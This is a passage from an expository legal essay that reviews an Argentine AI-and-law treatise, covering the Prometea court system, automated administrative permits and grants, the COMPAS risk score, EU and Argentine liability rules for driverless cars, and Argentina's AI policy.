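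A system can have some of these properties without the others. Prometea may be fully traceable, but it gave the wrong answer in more than a quarter of the city's traffic cases.

In the same article, Corvalán proposed checking systems that affect fundamental rights in three phases: verification, validation and evaluation. During verification, experts check that the system is consistent, complete, correct and free of redundancy, if possible by working through the process themselves and looking for discrepancies. He added a *principle of the impartial validator*, under which nobody who designed, trained or developed a system may take part in validating it, and the law should require public authorities to be involved.

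This is a good rule, but Prometea's published accuracy tests do not meet it, because the team that trained the system also marked its answers. To his credit, Corvalán published the result for each of the 18 files and the poor figure for the city. Without them, nobody outside the project could have compared Prometea with a clerk who decides without reading the files.

### Permits, grants and the reserve of humanity

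Corvalán, Gustavo Sá Zeichen and Lihué Albertsen wrote the volume's main chapter on public administration. *El control judicial de la actividad administrativa automatizada* (Muñoz, 2022) adopts the chapter's central distinction between two ways of making rules through software. In *mirror* rule-making, officials translate an existing legal rule into code. They still make the decision, but they make it before any individual case arises. In rule-making *based on AI*, the system supplies the core of the decision. If even the experts don't know why the system produced its result, the officials have made an "illegitimate algorithmic delegation" of a power that the law entrusted to them, and the decision is arbitrary.

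Suppose a city lets cafés put tables outside if the pavement is at least three metres wide, the café is insured and the owner has no unpaid fines. A program can check all three conditions and issue the permit, which is then an automated administrative act. Muñoz treats it as an ordinary administrative act that differs only in how the authority produces it, because people designed and approved the system even if no official reviewed this café's case.

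If the programmer wrote "more than three metres" instead of "at least three", a café with a pavement of exactly three metres would be refused. According to Muñoz, the owner can challenge the refusal as she would any individual decision, and can also challenge the program as she would a regulation. The second route is more valuable because it would help every other café with a three-metre pavement.

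Muñoz lists extra conditions that a judge should check. A law must specifically authorise this kind of automation and name the body responsible for programming, supervising and auditing it. The authority must publish the specifications and programs, and protect the integrity and confidentiality of the data. If the authority breaks one of these rules, Muñoz, citing the Spanish lawyer Isaac Martín Delgado, says the judge should ask whether the breach left the person unable to defend herself, and whether an official working by conventional means would have reached the same result. On this test, the owner with three metres of pavement should win, but an owner with two metres might lose even if the city had not published its code.

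Translating a regulation into code usually takes more judgment than the word "mirror" suggests. If the regulation requires "adequate" insurance, the programmer has to enter a sum, and choosing that sum creates a new rule. The official with authority over permits should approve that choice openly, which is a good reason for officials to test and validate the program themselves, as Muñoz demands.

A discretionary grant is different because there is no rule to translate. Suppose the city funds the ten cultural projects "of greatest value to the neighbourhood", and a model trained on past awards ranks 300 applications. The model may favour organisations that write polished applications, although no official decided that polish should count. The chapter rejects this sort of delegation, at least if nobody can explain the ranking.

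The *reserve of humanity*, a principle in the chapter's title that Muñoz takes from the Spanish scholar Juli Ponce Solé, would leave the final choice to people. The chapter also calls for "sufficient" human control afterwards. A committee that spent one eight-hour day on the 300 applications would have 96 seconds for each, which is too little for sufficient control. It would do better to let a program reject applications that arrived late or lack a budget, and then read the rest properly.

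Muñoz justifies the reserve partly by arguing that machines lack empathy, creativity and critical thinking. This argument was stronger in 2022 than it is now, because a current language model could write a persuasive assessment of all 300 projects, though its stated reasons might not match how it produced the ranking. Responsibility is a better basis for the principle, because a court can question an official about her choice and her superiors can discipline her for abusing her power. This reason would still apply if the model's rankings were excellent.

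Muñoz also sees a more modest role for AI in discretionary decisions. A system can show an authority how it has decided similar cases, which makes it harder to depart from them without explanation. The grants committee might learn that eight of its last ten awards went to the city centre, and could then justify the pattern or change it.

### COMPAS and decisions about liberty

María Lumiento's essay on prediction, proof and criminal law examines COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 by comparing them with a reference population, using factors such as age at first offence, education and past failures to comply with court orders. Corvalán had relied on an investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica, which followed more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Of those whom COMPAS marked as likely to commit a violent crime, only 20%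 were charged with one within two years. For offences of any kind, the figure was 61%.

ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 77% more likely than white defendants to get a higher risk score for violent crime, after controlling for criminal history, later offending, age and sex. The developer, Northpointe, disputed the analysis. The COMPAS questionnaire doesn't ask about race, although several of the answers are correlated with race. Corvalán's claim that American tools of this kind take race into account in their source code is therefore overstated, at least for COMPAS.

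In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis challenged his sentence partly because COMPAS used his sex in assessing him. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016 but held that a score must not be the deciding factor. Corvalán thought Argentina's constitution and human rights treaties were stricter and ruled out such an opaque tool in parole decisions. He acknowledged that legal systems differ on this point, since juries in the English-speaking world convict people without giving reasons.

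Lumiento's pairing of prediction with proof suggests that opacity is only part of the problem with risk scores. Trial evidence concerns what the defendant did, while a risk score describes how often people who gave similar answers were later charged. Even if the formula were published, a defendant could show that an answer was wrong but couldn't rebut what those other people did.

Flora Acselrad and six co-authors discuss the use of AI in decisions about people's liberty during criminal proceedings. The purpose of the decision matters as much as the quality of the tool. Argentine judges may generally detain someone before trial only to prevent flight or interference with the investigation, and even a perfectly accurate forecast of reoffending would not address either risk. It would be more relevant to parole, after a conviction.

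Other essays in this part of the volume cover policing and investigation. Alejandro Puglia writes about AI in security, and Daniela Dupuy writes about cybercrime and digital investigations. A program that searches a seized phone for relevant messages raises fewer of these problems than a risk score, because it leads to evidence that both sides can examine.

Muñoz explains that Argentina's data protection law voids any judicial decision or administrative act that assesses human conduct solely on the basis of an automated profile. But a judge who cites a risk score and one other reason has probably complied. Muñoz also cites the legal scholar Carlos Amunátegui Perelló, who doubts that any judge would dare to release a prisoner if a program put the risk of reoffending at 90%. Newspapers may report a mistaken release, but a judge who keeps a harmless person in prison will probably never find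 out.

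## Regulation and liability for harm

La Ley's flyer for Corvalán's treatise lists three infographics that are missing from the known volumes. It gives no authors for them, and no chapters on the same subjects are known. Two of them present official documents, UNESCO's first draft recommendation on the ethics of AI and a European Parliament resolution on civil liability. The title of the third, on AI "in traffic accidents", could refer equally well to driverless cars or to Prometea's test on traffic-accident judgments.

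UNESCO's draft recommendation dates from September 2020, and its member states, including Argentina, adopted the final version in November 2021. The non-binding text sets out values and principles, such as proportionality, privacy and human oversight, and advises governments on areas from education to health. Its main point on liability is that a person or a legal entity such as a company must always bear ultimate responsibility for an AI system, and that states shouldn't give the system legal personality. Otherwise a manufacturer might avoid liability, and people harmed by a robot could claim only against the robot, which would have no assets to compensate them.

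### The European Parliament's scheme

The Parliament adopted its liability resolution on 20 October 2020, the same day as the ethics resolution covered in an infographic in volume I. The Parliament cannot propose EU legislation, so it attached a draft regulation and asked the European Commission to put it forward.

The draft makes the *operator* of an AI system liable, and a system can have two kinds of operator. The *frontend operator* benefits from running the system and has some control over its risks, like a company with a fleet of driverless taxis. The *backend operator* continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support, like the company that maintains the taxis' driving software. Someone who uses the system, such as a passenger, is liable only if she also meets one of these definitions.

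The next step is to classify the system. A system is high-risk if it works autonomously and has a significant potential to cause harm at random, beyond what people can reasonably expect. An annex was to list these systems, and an early draft included vehicles at the two highest levels of automation. The operator of a high-risk system has *strict liability*, a duty to compensate for harm without proof of fault. The operator is liable even if it took every reasonable care or the system acted autonomously. *Force majeure*, an extraordinary outside event, is a defence, and compensation falls if the victim contributed to the harm.

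For all other systems, liability depends on fault, but the operator has to prove that it was not at fault. Suppose a shop's cleaning robot, which isn't on the high-risk list, knocks over a customer. The shop could defend itself by proving that it chose a suitable robot, set it up properly, monitored it and installed the available updates. National law would determine the compensation.

The draft limits compensation for harm from high-risk systems to €2 million for death or physical injury, and to €1 million for property damage or for serious non-material harm that causes a verifiable financial loss. These are totals for one incident, so several victims may have to share them. Frontend operators must carry liability insurance that covers these amounts, and backend operators need adequate business or product liability insurance. Existing compulsory insurance, such as motor insurance, can satisfy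 the requirement if it covers the AI system's operation.

### A pedestrian and a driverless taxi

Suppose a driverless taxi hits a pedestrian who is crossing with the light. A fleet company rents the taxi from its owner and runs it, while the manufacturer maintains the software. The pedestrian's medical costs, lost earnings and other losses come to the equivalent of €2.4 million.

Under the Parliament's scheme, assuming the annex lists the taxi, she must prove her losses and that the taxi's AI-driven operation caused them, but she doesn't have to find the error in the software. The fleet company is the frontend operator and must pay €2 million, which leaves her €400,000 short. If the taxi also injured a second pedestrian with losses of €1.6 million, the two claims would total €4 million and each victim would receive half of their losses, or €1.2 million and €800,000. The manufacturer is a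 backend operator, but because it is also the producer, the draft leaves its liability to the EU's product liability rules. To recover from it, she would have to prove that the taxi was defective.

Argentina's Civil and Commercial Code imposes strict liability under an older doctrine. Article 1757 covers harm from risky or defective things and from risky activities, and Argentine courts have long treated a moving car as a risky thing. Article 1758 makes both the owner and the *guardian* of the thing liable. The guardian is whoever uses, directs and controls the thing, personally or through others, or whoever profits from it. The pedestrian must prove her losses and that the taxi caused them. Showing that the taxi struck her is normally enough to prove causation. Neither a city permit nor a perfect maintenance record is a defence.

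| | Parliament's 2020 scheme | Argentine code |
|---|---|---|
| Whom she can sue without proving fault or a defect | Fleet company | Fleet company and owner, perhaps also the manufacturer |
| What she must prove | Her losses, and that the taxi's AI-driven operation caused them | Her losses, and that the taxi caused them |
| Main defences | Force majeure; her own contribution | Her own conduct; a third party's act; an unforeseeable event outside the car's ordinary risks |
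| Limit on compensation | €2 million for physical injury | None |
| Time to sue | 30 years | 3 years |

For this pedestrian, the Argentine rules are better in most respects. She can claim her full losses and can also sue the owner. The Parliament's scheme gives her much longer to sue, which would matter if an injury became apparent late. It also requires insurance designed for the risks of AI, although Argentine law already requires cars to carry third-party cover. A legislator who copied the European text unchanged could leave seriously injured people worse off.

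Either way, the defendants will argue mainly about causation. If the pedestrian had run out against the light, an Argentine judge could reduce or refuse her compensation. An unexpected decision by the software should not help the defendants, because such decisions are part of the risk that a driverless car creates.

### Guardians, passengers and manufacturers

*Daños derivados de la inteligencia artificial* (Cossari, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) appeared just before a national conference of civil lawyers that had chosen AI damage as a topic. One contributor, Diego Lo Giudice, thinks Argentina can deal with driverless cars for now without changing its civil code. He cites the European Parliament's resolution as making the operator of an AI system strictly liable, although it does so only for high-risk systems.

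For Lo Giudice, the hardest question is whether the person in a fully driverless car is its guardian. Those who say she isn't compare her to a potted plant, since she may have no steering wheel or pedals and no say in how the car responds to danger. Lo Giudice replies that a guardian never had to be the driver, and that she chose to put the car on the road and can tell it where to go and when to stop or park.

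This is convincing for someone who sends her own car across town. It is much less convincing for a taxi passenger, who also chooses a destination but has never been the guardian of a taxi with a human driver. If benefit alone made someone a guardian, almost anyone who benefited from a car could be liable. A national conference in 2009 unanimously required control as well as benefit, although the later code joins them with "or". Lo Giudice himself finds such broad liability excessive. For taxis, he would hold the company liable, which may have more control over a car it steers by GPS than over one an employee drives.

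He also accepts that the manufacturer can be a guardian if it keeps control of the car's decisions through software updates. This would help the pedestrian, who may not be covered by Argentina's consumer protection law. Article 40 of that law makes everyone in the supply chain liable for a defective or risky product, but a passer-by has no obvious consumer relationship with the taxi company. Lo Giudice argues that Articles 1757 and 1758 can lead to the same result. If the owner failed to install an update, Lo Giudice would ask whether it was compulsory and whether its absence contributed decisively to the accident.

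Two Supreme Court decisions, *Seoane* (1997) and *Camargo* (2002), could complicate her claim against the owner. In both, the court let registered owners avoid liability by proving that they had already handed the car over to someone else, even if they had not reported the sale. The owner of a driverless car might likewise argue that it had no control over the car at the time of the accident. Lo Giudice thinks this contradicts the current code, which makes owner and guardian liable separately, and the text of Article 1758 supports him.

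Software that isn't part of a car fits these rules less well. The civil code defines things as material objects, so someone who loses money because of a faulty credit-scoring program would probably have to show that using it was a risky activity. Matilde Pérez, another contributor to Cossari and colleagues, would treat AI systems as manufactured products and apply consumer law to them as well as civil liability. She also wants Argentine law to cover *development risks*, which are defects that were undetectable with the knowledge available when the product went on sale. That would protect victims of a system whose dangerous behavior emerges only later, but manufacturers would have to insure against risks they can't yet measure.

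### What became of the European models

Instead of adopting the Parliament's scheme as it stood, the Commission proposed two directives in September 2022. One of them, the AI liability directive, would have kept fault as the basis of a claim but made claims easier to prove. It would have given victims access to evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw this proposal, and later did so. Strict liability for operators, the central idea in the text on La Ley's flyer, never became EU law.

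The second proposal did become law in 2024, as a new product liability directive. It replaces the 1985 directive, which made producers strictly liable for defective products but left victims to prove the defect. Danesi, in *Inteligencia Artificial y Derecho del Consumo*, a doctoral thesis from about 2023, argued that the old rules needed a broader concept of a product, continuing responsibility for updates and, urgently, a lighter burden of proof for victims. The new directive largely provides all three. It covers software, holds manufacturers responsible for defects that come from updates under their control, and lets a court order them to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely.

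EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date. It sets no limit on compensation. But the pedestrian would still have to prove a defect or have one presumed, so a claim against the taxi's manufacturer would remain harder than her claim against the fleet company under the 2020 scheme. Danesi listed human rights and algorithmic bias as "the great absentees" from the proposal. The final directive doesn't fill that gap, since discrimination alone does not give rise to a claim.

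The EU AI Act, proposed by the Commission in April 2021 and in force since August 2024, tries to prevent harm but doesn't give an injured person a right to compensation. It bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on those who build or use high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Most of its high-risk rules don't apply directly to driverless cars, which it leaves to vehicle safety legislation, but it covers court software more directly. A program that helps judges interpret the facts or the law generally counts as high-risk, while one that performs a narrow administrative task may not. Prometea's drafting of opinions would therefore be more likely to count as high-risk than PretorIA's labelling.

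The Act applies in stages. Its bans took effect in February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, in August 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were to follow in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products in August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the last two stages to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The change required the approval of the Parliament and the Council, so the Official Journal is a more reliable source for the current dates than commentary from 2024.

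### Public policy without a general law

In his essay in volume I, Jorge Vilas Díaz Colodrero calls for a public policy on AI. A public policy can train judges, fund research and decide which systems a ministry should buy, all before anyone is hurt. Liability rules can compensate an injured pedestrian and give companies a reason to be careful, but they don't do these other things. However, the next government can abandon a public policy, and a citizen usually can't sue when a programme loses its budget.

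Argentina has mostly taken this approach, though not necessarily because of the essay. A July 2025 dossier from Argentina's library of Congress, the Biblioteca del Congreso de la Nación, lists an AI programme created in 2021 and three measures from 2023: recommendations for trustworthy AI, a transparency and data protection programme, and an interministerial committee. In 2024 the Ministry of Security created a unit to apply AI to policing. Ministries and agencies adopted all of these measures by administrative decision, without a statute on AI.

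According to the dossier, Argentina's Congress had not passed a general AI law by July 2025. The dossier lists 13 Senate bills on AI and related matters. Five proposed general rules. These included Flavio Fama's 2024 framework for developing, selling and using AI systems and a 2025 bill by Silvia Sapag and five colleagues. Three others concerned education. In the lower house, Danya Tavela proposed rules for AI in national public administration, and other deputies wanted to address AI-generated election disinformation. Bills lapse if Congress doesn't act on them in time, so some older ones may need to be reintroduced.

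It is unclear whether Congress has passed a general AI law since then. The Biblioteca del Congreso de la Nación points to the Civil and Commercial Code and the consumer protection law for damage claims, so the pedestrian already has a claim without an AI law. The lack of one matters more to people whose claims the code handles badly, such as someone who is refused a loan because of a biased score.

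### Corvalán's position after 2021

Corvalán's view of legislation is harder to establish than his enthusiasm for AI. In a record published by the Gobierno de la Ciudad de Buenos Aires (2022), a Dr Santarelli called for minimum standards based on a system's degree of automation, with driverless cars in the EU as an example. A Dr Corvalán, probably the treatise's director, then spoke about AI's limited abilities at the time and its reliance on correlations. These remarks repeat the argument of his essay in volume I but take no position on Santarelli's proposal.

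The 2024 Spanish treatise on the AI Act opens with a part on the Act's international context, particularly in Europe and Latin America, which includes a contribution by Corvalán and María Victoria Carro. Cotino Hueso, one of the treatise's two coordinators, calls their perspective "invaluable". He himself hopes the Act will influence legislation around the world, but he doesn't say whether Corvalán and Carro recommend the European approach for Argentina.

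Between 2018 and 2020, Corvalán called for traceability, understandable explanations and compulsory human supervision, and the AI Act has similar requirements for high-risk systems. His principle of the impartial validator would also keep developers from validating their own systems, whereas the Act lets the providers of many high-risk systems assess their own compliance. He could therefore support much of the Act without contradicting these proposals, and could also criticise it as too lenient.

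Corvalán's known public statements since 2021 mostly encourage people to adopt AI. They are compatible with a general law, separate rules for courts and public offices, or the administrative measures Argentina has used so far. There is no good evidence that he has changed his position on regulation, and his view of the bills before Congress in 2025 and 2026 is unclear.
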